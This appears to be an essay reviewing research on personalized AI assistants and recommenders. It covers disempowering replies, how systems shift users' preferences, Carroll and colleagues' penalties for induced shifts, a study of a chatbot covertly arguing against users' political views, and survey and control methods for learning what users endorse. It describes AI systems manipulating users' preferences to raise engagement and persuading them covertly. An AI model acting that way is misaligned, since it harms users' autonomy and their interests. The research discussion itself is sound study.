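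A further test suggests that developers can limit the damage. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, then had a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies pick the best of up to 32 for each prompt. Its picks were about as disempowering as replies chosen at random. A model trained only on thumbs-up ratings would probably do worse, because users rated disempowering conversations more favorably than usual. The developer of the student's model would also have to choose between using her thumbs-up ratings directly and combining them with other standards.

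### Help that replaces practice or company

An assistant could remember the student accurately, never flatter her, and still leave her worse off by her own standards. Before she had the assistant, she spent an hour on Thursday evenings doing calculus with two classmates, and they explained the hard steps to each other. Now she uses it to finish alone in 20 minutes. Each solution is correct, and she would still say so the next day, but she is losing both the practice and her classmates' company.

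To show that an assistant causes this, researchers would have to give it to some people at random, record what they stopped doing, and later test what they could do without it. They would also have to ask whether people valued what they gave up, because losing a skill isn't always harmful. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They count lost skills as disempowering only when people need them to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to them, or to act on their values. By that standard, the student could forget how to format a lab report without harm, but forgetting how to solve an integral would matter because she took the course to learn it.

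Their study did not measure skills, and neither did the two longer experiments on personalized chatbots. Those experiments are more informative about company.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested personalization more directly in *Tailored to you*. For five days in a row, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking a chatbot for relationship advice. One version had no information about them. A memory-based version received summaries of their earlier sessions, and a survey-based version received a description that another model had written from a long questionnaire.

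Over the five days, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent and more useful. Personalization had no detectable effect on closeness or on regret about the information people had shared or the decisions they had made. In a final task, people looked for new uses for a household object and could accept the chatbot's suggestions, some of which were impossible. Those with a personalized version accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others did. The study was designed to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller effects.

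Some smaller differences did appear. The table compares each personalized version with the unpersonalized one. The researchers corrected for the number of tests on the preregistered outcomes but not on the exploratory ones, so chance could easily explain some of the exploratory differences.

| | Memory-based | Survey-based | Type of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort asking human experts for advice | No clear difference | Higher | Preregistered |
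| Plausible suggestions accepted in the final task | More | No clear difference | Exploratory |
| Personal details shared in the chats | Rose faster over the five days | No clear difference on average | Exploratory |
| Readiness to take the chatbot's advice | Lower on day one | Lower on day one, then rose faster | Exploratory |
| Belief that it is acceptable to seek advice from chatbots | Lower | Lower | Exploratory |
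| Belief that it is acceptable to seek care from chatbots | Lower | No clear difference | Exploratory |

Memory can't explain the memory-based version's result on day one, because there were no earlier sessions to remember. Akbulut and colleagues think the model's instructions for personalizing may explain it.

The first row matters most for the student's study group. After five days of advice from a chatbot, people who used the unpersonalized or memory-based version had become less comfortable asking other people for advice. Those who used the survey-based version showed no such decline for friends or experts, although only the difference for experts was statistically significant, and the researchers had changed their planned analysis of this outcome. They suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, while one that remembers earlier conversations seems more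 like a friend and so replaces friends more easily. That doesn't explain why people who used the unpersonalized version, which remembered nothing, showed the same decline. Regular use seems a more likely cause than memory, but the experiment can't confirm this because every group used a chatbot.

The study also did not test the kind of personalization that would serve a disavowed habit. The researchers told the model to use what people had stated about themselves and not to speculate further, so it never inferred from someone's behavior that she liked a certain kind of help. The result is reassuring about an assistant that remembers what the student said on Sunday, but much less so about one that infers her preferences from how she uses it on weeknights.

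Five days may also be too short. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk with a version of Llama for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to make its behavior anything from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They tested whether liking, the pleasure people take in an experience, would diverge from wanting, the drive to seek it again. They measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the model after each chat, and wanting by how sad people felt each week when the conversations ended.

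Liking and wanting did diverge. After the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points, partly because people had come to find the cold versions more engaging. People also became sadder about ending their conversations, especially in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. Those who used the warm versions were sadder throughout. For 23% of participants, wanting rose over the month while liking fell. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person developed that pattern.

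In the month-long trial, early ratings overstated how engaging people would find a warm model a few weeks later, which is a problem for developers who train on first impressions. The researchers set the model's warmth themselves and did not adapt it to anyone's behavior, so the result isn't evidence about logs. Some versions could read the person's earlier chats. People noticed, and saw those versions as slightly more like a friend, but memory had no detectable effect on liking or on emotional and social health. Memory also changed little in the five-day trial.

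Kirk and colleagues did not ask people whether they approved of wanting something more while liking it less, so the trial can't separate those who disavowed the habit from those who didn't. Some people who are sad to lose a daily chat that has grown a little dull may wish they cared less. Others can be sad without wanting to be rid of the feeling, just as people miss colleagues they had stopped finding interesting.

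The trial offers some evidence about whether a chatbot takes time from better things. Four weeks with a warm version did not measurably change people's loneliness or social connection compared with a cold one. People who discussed their emotions with the model ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. The researchers suspect that emotional chats took time from something more useful, but they did not record what participants would otherwise have done. The chats were also short. A student who gives up an hour a week with her study group loses more company than most participants could have lost in ten minutes a day, and she also loses the practice, which the trial did not examine.

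## When personalization changes the preferences it learns from

A student who no longer practices with her classmates will find hints harder to use, so she has more reason to ask for finished solutions. Her assistant has helped to change what she wants, which is called a preference shift. Her later requests will show the new preference, but not how it developed.

### How the log comes to agree with the estimate

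*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a personalized assistant aims at the preferences it currently infers. The user then adapts to its replies, and her later requests fit the assistant's estimate of her preferences better than her earlier ones did.

Suppose that early in the term the student would prefer a finished solution for 60% of her problems and a hint for the rest, so her taste for solutions is 0.6. The assistant infers that solutions are the better bet and always gives them. Suppose also that each week of this moves her taste a fifth of the way toward 1. The gap starts at 0.4 and shrinks by a fifth every week, so after *n* weeks:

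taste = 1 − 0.4 × 0.8ⁿ

The student's taste reaches 0.68 after one week, 0.74 after two and about 0.87 after five. The assistant does the same thing every night, so the share of replies that match what she wants rises from 60% to 87% only because her taste changes. In the log this looks like success, and an engineer would probably conclude that the assistant had got to know her.

If the assistant had always given hints, and each week of hints had moved her taste for solutions a fifth of the way toward 0, that taste would have fallen to about 0.20. The assistant's replies would then have matched her wishes 80% of the time. This log would also look like success, and neither log would show which outcome she endorses.

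The numbers are invented, but people do adapt in this way. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their first preference was weak or uncertain. Franklin and colleagues add that people generally prefer activities they find easier. Both effects could apply to the student, who has never tried working from hints close to a deadline and gets less practice each week.

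An assistant may also keep acting on a preference that the user has dropped. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 leading models on months of conversation in which users' preferences changed, and all 25 sometimes answered according to the old preference. Users can correct these errors, but they may also adapt to them. If the student got used to hints during a holiday but her assistant kept giving her solutions, she could get used to solutions again, which would make its outdated estimate accurate.

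Continuing to use an assistant can look like approval. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) illustrates this with a scene in which a model takes a user's continued interaction as evidence that they prefer to finish a report before resting.

### Why a system may gain from changing people

The student's assistant changed her by accident, but some training methods reward a system for changing people. Suppose a classmate who prefers hints makes ten requests a week. She accepts seven out of ten hints but only five out of ten solutions. If her assistant gave her only solutions for two weeks, she would get used to them and start accepting nine out of ten.

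An assistant that looks one week ahead will give her hints, because she would accept seven hints that week but only five solutions. Over ten weeks, hints would earn 70 acceptances and solutions would earn 5 + 5 + (8 × 8) = 74. An assistant trained to maximize the ten-week total would give her solutions from the start, even if it could predict perfectly that she prefers hints. An assistant can raise the number of replies she accepts either by predicting her preferences better or by changing her so that she is easier to satisfy.

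The assistant can manipulate her without planning to. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, reinforcing whatever behavior earns the most reward. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a growing trend of using it to maximize long-term engagement. Some tastes produce more engagement than others, perhaps because a platform has more content for them or because people with strong tastes click more. Training a recommender this way rewards it for moving people toward those tastes.

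Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a version of this for a simple case in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't go back after changing. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. The classmate's case meets this condition if her new taste is permanent, because nine is more than seven.

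Planning over shorter periods would protect the classmate, but it can encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait gets clicks today but makes people trust the recommendations less tomorrow, so only a system that plans further ahead has an incentive to avoid it. According to the 2024 paper, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Even with a longer horizon, though, a company may measure the wrong thing. Denton, Davani and colleagues observe in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) that recommender companies mostly define "long-term value" as retention or sustained engagement. The classmate's ten weeks of accepted solutions would score well on both.

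### Forecasting shifts and penalizing them

In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues propose estimating how a recommender would change people before a company deploys it. They start with records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. A model estimates each person's current preferences from their history and uses them to predict their next choice. By learning to predict choices, it also learns how preferences tend to change after people see certain content. The records don't include the preferences themselves, so the researchers have to assume how preferences lead to choices.

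The model can then forecast how a new recommender would affect a person's preferences. The new recommender picks some items, the model simulates the person's choice among them, and the researchers add that choice to her history. Repeating this many times gives a range of ways her preferences might change.

Finally, the researchers compare these futures with "safe" paths, meaning changes they trust not to be especially harmful. They use two. On the first, the person keeps her initial preferences. On the second, which they call natural, her preferences change as they would if the recommender showed her items at random. They train the new recommender to maximize the total, over all time steps *t*, of:

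*x*ₜ·*u*ₜ + ν₁(*x*ₜ·*u*₀) + ν₂(*x*ₜ·*n*ₜ)

Here *x*ₜ is the item she chooses, *u*ₜ is her preferences at that moment, *u*₀ is her initial preferences and *n*ₜ is her preferences on the natural path. Each product measures how well the item matches one of these sets of preferences. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ (nu) control how much the safe paths count. The objective penalizes a recommender for showing items that a person likes only because the recommender has changed her preferences.

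For the classmate, suppose both weights are 1 and her tastes would naturally have stayed the same. Over ten weeks, hints score 70 on each of the three terms, or 210 in total. Solutions score 82 by her changing tastes but only 50 on each of the other two terms, or 182 in total, so the assistant should now give hints. The method would not help the student, because her taste for solutions was already 0.6 at the start, so her initial preferences also favor solutions, whether or not she endorses them.

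Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users over ten steps. The table shows how well the chosen items matched each set of preferences, in the simulation's units.

| Preferences used to judge the items | Short-term, no penalty | Long-term, no penalty | Short-term, with penalty | Long-term, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
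| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement by pushing users toward one narrow set of tastes. The items they ended up choosing had almost no value by their initial preferences. The short-term recommender pushed users the same way, but less. Adding the penalty to the long-term recommender reduced its engagement by about 30% and kept users much closer to both safe paths.

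The penalized recommenders achieved a higher sum partly because they were trained on it. The researchers also gave the simulated users a tendency to drift toward tastes that were easier to satisfy, and made users with certain tastes more predictable. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty can work when the incentive exists, but not how strong the incentive is on real platforms.

A real company would also have to rely on the learned model, since it can't observe its users' true preferences. When Carroll and colleagues trained long-term recommenders on that model's simulated users, the penalized recommender still did far better than the unpenalized one, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36. But the model had estimated the unpenalized recommender's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. Such an estimate could make a harmful recommender look safer than it is, even though the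 model ranked the two recommenders correctly.

### Choosing the safe path

The hardest part is deciding which changes are safe. Treating initial preferences as safe discourages all change, which Carroll and colleagues say they don't want. It would also protect any habit that a person disavows but already had when the log began.

The natural path is meant to allow for ordinary changes of taste. Ideally, it would describe someone who could see and consider all the available content for herself, and random recommendations are a practical substitute for that ideal. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) call the general approach promising but its execution lacking. Randomness is even less suitable for an assistant, because nobody would use an assistant that gave random replies. A better comparison might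 be the student's term without any assistant. She might have kept practicing with her classmates, but she might also have copied solutions from a website, in which case the natural path would lead to the same habit.

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues examines which of a person's preferences should be used to judge an assistant's actions when the assistant can change those preferences. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He hates the first one, so the system loses 100 points, but it turns him into a believer, and he values each later one at 100. Showing him conspiracy theories is the best policy over any period longer than two steps if it is judged by how Bob feels at each moment. But no policy is best for both the original Bob, who would never have wanted to see them, and the converted Bob, who always does.

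Other ways of judging also have problems. Suppose a therapy chatbot learns its user's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If it keeps serving those initial preferences, it may go on encouraging the patterns when he would otherwise have begun to question them. Relearning his preferences later may not help, because by then he may sincerely ask for more of the same. Judging by his final preferences would allow any influence that ends with his approval. The researchers compared eight objectives and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical.

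The most cautious of the eight lets a system act only in ways that every version of the person would consider at least as good as doing nothing. For the student, this would allow replies in Spanish but probably wouldn't let the assistant choose between hints and solutions, which Bernheim and Rangel's rule also leaves unranked. Carroll and colleagues admit that doing nothing would often be the only permitted policy.

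Kanwal and Tran argue that this caution goes too far, because any system people use regularly will influence them. They instead propose limits on that influence. One is that the person, looking back with her final preferences, should not wish things had gone differently. Alone, this limit has the same weakness as judging by final preferences, since the converted Bob would have no regrets. Kanwal and Tran therefore combine it with other limits, including protection against manipulation, which someone still has to define.

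### Wishes about how preferences change

The numbers in Bob's story could also describe a child who hates piano lessons at first and later loves them, but most people would judge the piano teacher differently from the system that spread conspiracy theories. Ashton and Franklin conclude that a method can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones by studying causes alone, and must also consider people's meta-preferences, which are much like Frankfurt's second-order desires.

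Endorsed preferences can concern the tastes a person hopes to have as well as her current ones. One researcher dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he seems to be missing out on a whole area of cooking. A recommender that hid every mushroom recipe would serve his current taste but make the change he wants less likely.

People also care how their preferences change. The student might welcome a growing taste for hints if it came from practice, but object if the assistant had secretly made its solutions confusing to put her off them, even though her preferences would end up the same. Franklin and colleagues cite an argument that unconscious influence is wrong because it leaves people unable to understand why they have the preferences they do. On that view, it is acceptable for people's preferences to change through learning they chose to do, but not through manipulation or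 induced addiction.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change a user and ask for her consent first, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. The 2022 method could make the prediction, and her answer would replace the researchers' guess about which path is safe. But they acknowledge that a system might first change what she wants to become and then get her sincere consent to the other changes. They regard such meta-preferences as more stable than ordinary preferences, but nobody knows how hard they would be for a recommender to change.

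Education is a good test of their argument, because much of its purpose is to change people. In the earlier example, five weeks of hints reduced the student's taste for solutions from 0.6 to 0.20, while five weeks of solutions raised it to 0.87. The first change is larger, so a penalty for departing from her initial preferences would penalize a tutor who gives hints more than an assistant that gives solutions. Judging the changes by her own wishes is more sensible and favors the tutor, since she took the course to learn calculus and says on Sundays that she wants to work from hints.

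A student's wishes can't always settle whether it is right to change her preferences. She can't fully know in advance what it would be like to enjoy mathematics, and if she approves afterward, the course itself may be the reason. Her wishes are also not the only possible justification for influencing her. Schools teach children who would rather be elsewhere, and Kanwal and Tran note that many institutions deliberately cultivate values such as fairness and tolerance. But schools usually answer to parents and the public for what they teach, and a company that adjusts an assistant to increase its use has no comparable claim to decide what its users should want.

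The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues partly supports Ashton and Franklin's case. It lists as a limitation that people in its mathematical model can judge outcomes but can't directly judge a change from one set of preferences to another, and it suggests extending the model so that they can.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Chatbots may have less covert influence on people's political opinions than some fear. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same before having a single openly persuasive conversation.

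The covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments, which assign people to persuasive conversations, probably overstate the risk to democracy, because chatbots can't force anyone into such a conversation.

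Despite their result, other studies have found that AI models can persuade people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity. In the voice conversations of *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), models changed people's opinions even without instructions to persuade. The covert chatbot may have had few chances to argue, since economic policy probably doesn't come up often when people want help with a recipe or an email.

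Opinions on policy may be a poor guide to homework habits, partly because homework comes up every weeknight. The covert chatbot also had to argue against what people already believed, whereas an assistant fitted to the student's log gives her more of what she already asks for, so she has no argument to notice or resist.

Her habit could grow without any change in her opinions. After five weeks of getting finished solutions, she might still say on Sunday that hints are better, so a survey of her views would show no effect. But what she does on Monday would change, as would how well she can solve a problem alone. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI first made them more productive and then eroded their expertise. That kind of change builds up through use, so an experiment on persuasion would not detect it.

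The figure of a fifth per week is invented, and none of this shows that personalization strengthens habits that much. To measure the effect, researchers could randomly assign students either an assistant that adapts to their logs or one that keeps to a fixed mix of hints and solutions. At the end of the term, they could offer everyone the same choice between a hint and a solution. If the first group chose more solutions, the adapting assistant would have changed what they wanted. Asking students at the start what they hoped to learn would help show whether the change was welcome.

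## Ways of asking users what they endorse

The student's requests can't show what she hopes to learn from her calculus course, so someone has to ask her. Companies already ask users many questions, some of which take one tap to answer, while others require a written description or a look back over a week of use. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) is the usual starting point for judging how well such questions work. It is a report from a workshop where 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms, shared what they knew. Much of the evidence comes from internal company experiments that outsiders can't check.

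### One question about one item

An item-level survey asks a person about a single post or video, for example whether it was worth her time. Platforms usually ask a random sample of viewers. This is an advantage over clicks and button presses, most of which come from a small number of very active people, but only if the people sampled answer.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks users "Are you satisfied with this video?" and offers the answers satisfied, dissatisfied and uncertain. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that the question appears on about 0.5% of video views and that, when it appears, people click on it less than 2% of the time. That gives at most about one answer for every 10,000 views. At that rate, someone who watched 100 videos a day would answer about once every three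 months.

Kuaishou trains a separate part of its ranking model on these answers because the far larger volume of data on clicks and viewing time would otherwise outweigh them. Li and colleagues checked the answers against behavior and found that people engaged more with the videos they called satisfying, which suggests that they weren't tapping at random. This doesn't show that the question can detect a habit people disavow, since a video that someone enjoys at midnight and regrets in the morning would score high on both engagement and satisfaction. The researchers say they designed the question to capture the immediate experience of a video, not longer-term interests or values.

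Kuaishou also shows the question only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so people who swipe away immediately never see it.

### Predicting the answers of people nobody asked

Because survey answers are scarce, platforms train models to predict what everyone else would have said. The models learn from the people who answered, using records of their behavior and details of the items they rated. They then estimate how any user would rate any item, and the platform adds that estimate to its ranking. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using such surveys.

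One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, which means they accounted for about 4% of the variation in those answers. Such predictions can still improve a feed on average when a platform is choosing among thousands of videos, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular person endorses a particular video.

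More recent models seem to do better, though the figures measure different things. Facebook asks some viewers of Reels, its short videos, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that a model trained on the answers was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the company's earlier rule of thumb. When the model predicted a match, viewers agreed 63.2% of the time, up from 48.3%.

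Facebook then tested the model on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. People apparently got videos closer to their interests. But someone can be very interested in celebrity gossip and still wish she watched less of it, and a model trained on this question will learn only about her interest.

*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared that question with two others on a large social media platform: "Was this video worth your time?" and how likely people were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Each question drew between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers. Answers about returning had correlations of only about 0.6 with answers to the other two questions, so the choice of question matters. Predictions of whether a person would come back the next day were 78% accurate without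 her answer about returning and 83% accurate with it. Answers to the other two questions made no significant difference.

The researchers then built a model to predict the answers about returning and used it to adjust the ranking. If the predicted chance of a favorable answer was above 0.76, the video got a fixed bonus. If it was below 0.38, the video lost points in proportion to the shortfall. Videos in between got no adjustment. Over 14 days, people returned very slightly more often and reported fewer posts.

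Choosing the question that best predicts behavior makes sense for a company that wants people to return, but it is a bad way to choose a question about endorsement. A question about returning asks people to forecast their own behavior, so someone who expects to be back for more gossip tomorrow, and wishes she wouldn't be, should answer "very likely". When people do things they disavow, a question about what they approve of should predict their behavior less well. A company that keeps only the most predictive questions may therefore discard the ones it most needs.

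### Buttons and settings

User controls let people directly change what a system shows or does, for example by tapping "not interested", muting a word or turning on a tutoring mode. Most platforms at the 2024 workshop said that only a few percent of their users used any control apart from following accounts. Making controls easier to find can greatly increase participation, by as much as tenfold on one platform.

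The taps can be useful even when people rarely use them. Facebook found that people use negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. But when it added a model of what people would dislike, based on simple signals such as closing a post, users' ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%.

Settings are harder to interpret because of their defaults. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document about an option to hide the number of likes on posts. Only 0.72% of people turned it on when it was off by default, but 35% left it on when it was on by default. Either figure could be mistaken for the share of people who wanted to hide likes, but most of the difference must come from people who hadn't noticed the setting or didn't care enough to change it.

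The same figures imply that about 65% of people turned the like counts back on when the default hid them. That is better evidence of a preference, because those people had to act. It also suggests that people will change a setting when they dislike its default. If the student's assistant started in tutoring mode, its maker could learn more from which students switched it off, and what they were working on at the time, than from how many left it on.

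A button also doesn't record why someone pressed it. *PILOT* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025) describes a tool for shaping feeds on the social network Bluesky, which was tested in two studies, with seven and ten people. Seven participants found that the system had guessed wrongly why they reacted to a post. Each possible reason calls for a different change to the feed, as with the Twitter audit's question about similar tweets.

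Quick taps also leave behind stored rules that can stop matching what a person wants. Goyal and colleagues call the later work of clearing out these outdated rules "preference debt." If the student tapped "too long" on an explanation the night before a deadline, she could get short explanations for the rest of the term without remembering why.

### Goals in plain language

People can give their reasons if they write in sentences. In Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), *Shape Your Feed*, Meta researchers describe a system that takes typed or spoken requests such as "less clickbait", as well as taps on ready-made labels. A language model turns the requests into a written profile and scores how well each post fits it. The system removes posts that fit very badly and ranks the others by:

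final score = α × (fit with the profile) + (1 − α) × (predicted engagement)

The weight α determines how much a request counts. Suppose a user has asked for more science and less gossip. A gossip post has a fit of −0.2 and a predicted engagement of 0.9, while a science post has a fit of 0.6 and a predicted engagement of 0.3. If α is 0.3, the gossip post scores 0.57 and the science post 0.39, so gossip still ranks first. If α is 0.6, the gossip post scores 0.24 and the science post 0.48, so science ranks first. The user can't tell from the text box which value the company chose.

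In large experiments on a live platform, Xu and colleagues found that the system made feeds more relevant and improved how people felt about them. But such a system relies on people to write requests, and participants at the 2024 workshop had wondered how a platform could get users to write whole sentences when so few used simpler controls.

Written requests can still be useful to people who have a complaint. *Interactive Recommendation Agent with Active User Commands* (2025) compared typed commands with a menu of complaints for three months on the home page of a large Asian shopping platform. The gains were small, at most 3.3% for any group, and chronically dissatisfied users didn't benefit.

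Even people who are willing to write often leave out what matters to them. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* also reports an experiment with 400 Americans in which an interview helped. Everyone first described a feed they would like. Half then answered an AI interviewer's questions about the feed's purpose, topics and tone. The other half got written advice to think about the same things and described the feed again. Everyone then rated the top 20 posts from each description, without knowing which feed was which.

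People who were interviewed preferred the resulting feed to their first one by 48% to 29%, and the rest had no preference. Those who had only read the advice were almost evenly split, at 33% to 28%. So the follow-up questions probably helped more than the reminder to be thorough. One participant had asked for very funny videos but turned out to want political satire.

The interview had drawbacks too. Some people found the resulting feed repetitive because they had described what they wanted too narrowly. The session also took about 40 minutes, and the researchers paid people $11 for it, so a platform could not count on its users to spend that long.

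### Profiles that people can edit

A person can also correct a description the system has written, which takes less imagination than writing one from scratch. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind Instagram's Your Algorithm page. A language model proposes interests based on a user's recent activity, and the system drops any that her history doesn't support. She can then edit the list, for example by removing "Reality TV" and adding "Painting". Her edits override the system's later inferences until she changes them.

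When a user adds a new interest, such as painting, they have no history of clicks on it, so an ordinary ranking would place matching videos low. Instagram therefore searches for such videos, raises their scores for a while and can reserve some of the top places for them. In a randomized test, researchers removed these supports one after another and measured the share of newly added interests that led to a matching video on the same day. The share fell by 8.7 percentage points without the higher scores, by a further 11.1 without the reserved places, and by another 13.7 without the special search. Letting users edit their interests may therefore have little effect unless engineers also change the ranking.

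Guo and colleagues asked 393 people to check 7,261 of the displayed interests, and the participants rated about 88.5% of them accurate. But an "accurate" rating may mean only that the person watches such videos. If the student's assistant displayed "complete calculus solutions" as one of her interests, she would have to rate it accurate. She might never think of removing it unless the page also asked whether she wanted it to be true.

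*Co-Authoring the Self* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how many people will edit an AI-written description of their interests. The researchers first surveyed users of the film website MovieLens about its existing profile page. Of the 266 who gave complete answers, many wanted a short written account of their tastes. The researchers then built a page on which a language model summarized each person's recent interests, long-term likes and long-term dislikes. Users could rewrite all three summaries. The researchers offered the page to 1,775 active users for eight weeks, then studied the logs and surveyed those who had edited their summaries.

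During the eight weeks, 216 people (12%) edited their summaries at least once, and 96 at least twice. Most controls are used by only a few percent of people, but these were film enthusiasts, and the researchers had announced the page in a pop-up message. People removed or completely rewrote more than half of the sentences about what they disliked. For example, one person replaced a claim about disliking strong female characters with "Reality TV is garbage". People kept nearly two-thirds of the sentences about what they liked.

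The researchers had checked 100 sets of summaries against the groups of film tags behind them and judged 98% faithful. But a summary can match the data and still be wrong about the person. One participant reported often watching films with other people and rating them afterward, which made other people's choices look like the participant's own tastes.

People who edited once also later viewed 226% more films than those who didn't edit. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that editing led to deeper engagement, but there was no control group, and the people who edited had already been more active. The researchers adjusted for earlier activity, but that can't rule out that people edited because they were about to become more interested in films anyway. The edits also didn't affect recommendations, so the study can't show whether people would have liked the changes. Only 26 people completed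 the final survey, and they reported moderate satisfaction.

A plain-language profile may describe what a person tends to choose rather than what they endorse. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to summarize a person's preferences from their past choices. Its training examples included only summaries that helped another model predict the person's next choice, and further training rewarded summaries for the same thing. If a student usually chooses complete solutions but would endorse being given hints, "wants hints for calculus" would usually do worse on that test than "wants complete solutions". The student could read and change the resulting profile, but only if she found it and realized that it was open to question.

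### Approving a memory before it is saved

An assistant could instead ask the student to accept, reword or reject each proposed note before saving anything. That would be a large change from the memories that Dash and colleagues studied, nearly all of which ChatGPT had created without an explicit request. It would also differ from Shape Your Feed's message, which confirms a change after someone's profile has been updated.

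*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports the closest test of this idea, using a browser extension built for YouTube Shorts. If someone watches several gaming clips and then dislikes one, the extension suggests a preference to avoid video games, which she can add with a tap. When it is unclear whether a video matches a preference she has already given, the extension asks her. In a ten-day study of fifteen people, those who received these suggestions and questions refined their preferences 11.50 times each on average, compared with 0.14 times for those who had to initiate changes themselves.

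In the prompted group, people wanted to see 49.3% of the videos in their feeds, compared with 20.3% in the other group. The prompts can't account for the whole difference, because the extension also sent YouTube simulated viewing signals to steer its recommendations, automatically in one group and only on request in the other. Still, the difference in how often people revised their preferences is probably too large to be due to chance, even with a small sample.

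The weakness of this method is that suggestions are easy to agree to. Barua and colleagues did not test how many of the suggestions people would have thought of themselves, or would still endorse a month later. A student who sees "Prefers complete answers. Save?" at eleven at night may tap yes because the note is true that night, or just to close the box. If the assistant saves the note whenever she ignores it, the result will reflect inertia, as with the hidden like counts. The system also bases its suggestions on patterns in her log, so it may never suggest a kind of help she hasn't tried.

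### Looking back at past sessions

Some platforms start a visit by asking users about their whole previous visit instead of a single item. A 2023 YouTube survey listed possible problems with that day's home page, such as too much clickbait or too few new topics. A question like this lets people object to the mix of videos, which they can't do by rating one video at a time. Compass also shows people periodic summaries of what they have been watching and suggests preferences based on them.

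After Friday's quiz, the assistant could show the student the five problems she had brought to it that week, along with the help it gave on each, and ask her to mark where she would want the same help again. She might approve of the solution she used to check her own work and reject the one she copied without understanding. A company could use those marks to interpret her other requests, much as Milli and colleagues used "See less often" to interpret clicks.

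Asking later also causes problems. She may not remember how tired she was on Thursday. If the quiz was unusually hard, she may regret every solution, including the useful ones. And a company that asks at the start of the next session won't hear from people who were so unhappy that they didn't come back.

Answers about a period of use also tend to be too broad to guide a designer. The platforms at the workshop found that most ranking changes had too small an effect on overall satisfaction to detect reliably. One platform suggested asking users about single sessions, as a compromise between asking about an item and asking about their lives in general.

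### How wording, image and fatigue affect answers

Small differences in wording can change what people report. Participants at the workshop had often found that "Does this post make you angry?" got different answers from a question about whether the post would make people angry. They also found it hard to get ratings other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales, since a post doesn't have to be very good to be worth a few seconds of someone's time. YouTube responded with a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with mostly favorable options so that people could distinguish good videos from excellent ones.

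Because wording affects answers so much, a company can also choose the wording that gets the answer it wants. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can keep testing questions until it finds an innocuous one that justifies a controversial change. Before trusting a survey, readers should therefore ask how many other versions the company tried.

People also want to look good, even to a machine. Asking how other people would react makes an embarrassing answer easier to give, but the answer may then describe other people rather than the user. Asking what people would "ideally" read, as Khambatta and colleagues did, probably makes an admirable answer more tempting. A designer might try both wordings and trust an answer more if it stays the same.

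People also get tired of questions. Some stop answering, and others tap whichever answer is nearest. Meta gives more weight to answers from people who are less likely to respond. If new users answered half as often as regular ones, for instance, each of their answers could count twice as much. This corrects for differences the company can observe, such as age or how much someone uses the app. It can't correct for a bad mood that makes someone skip the question, unless the mood also shows up in the data.

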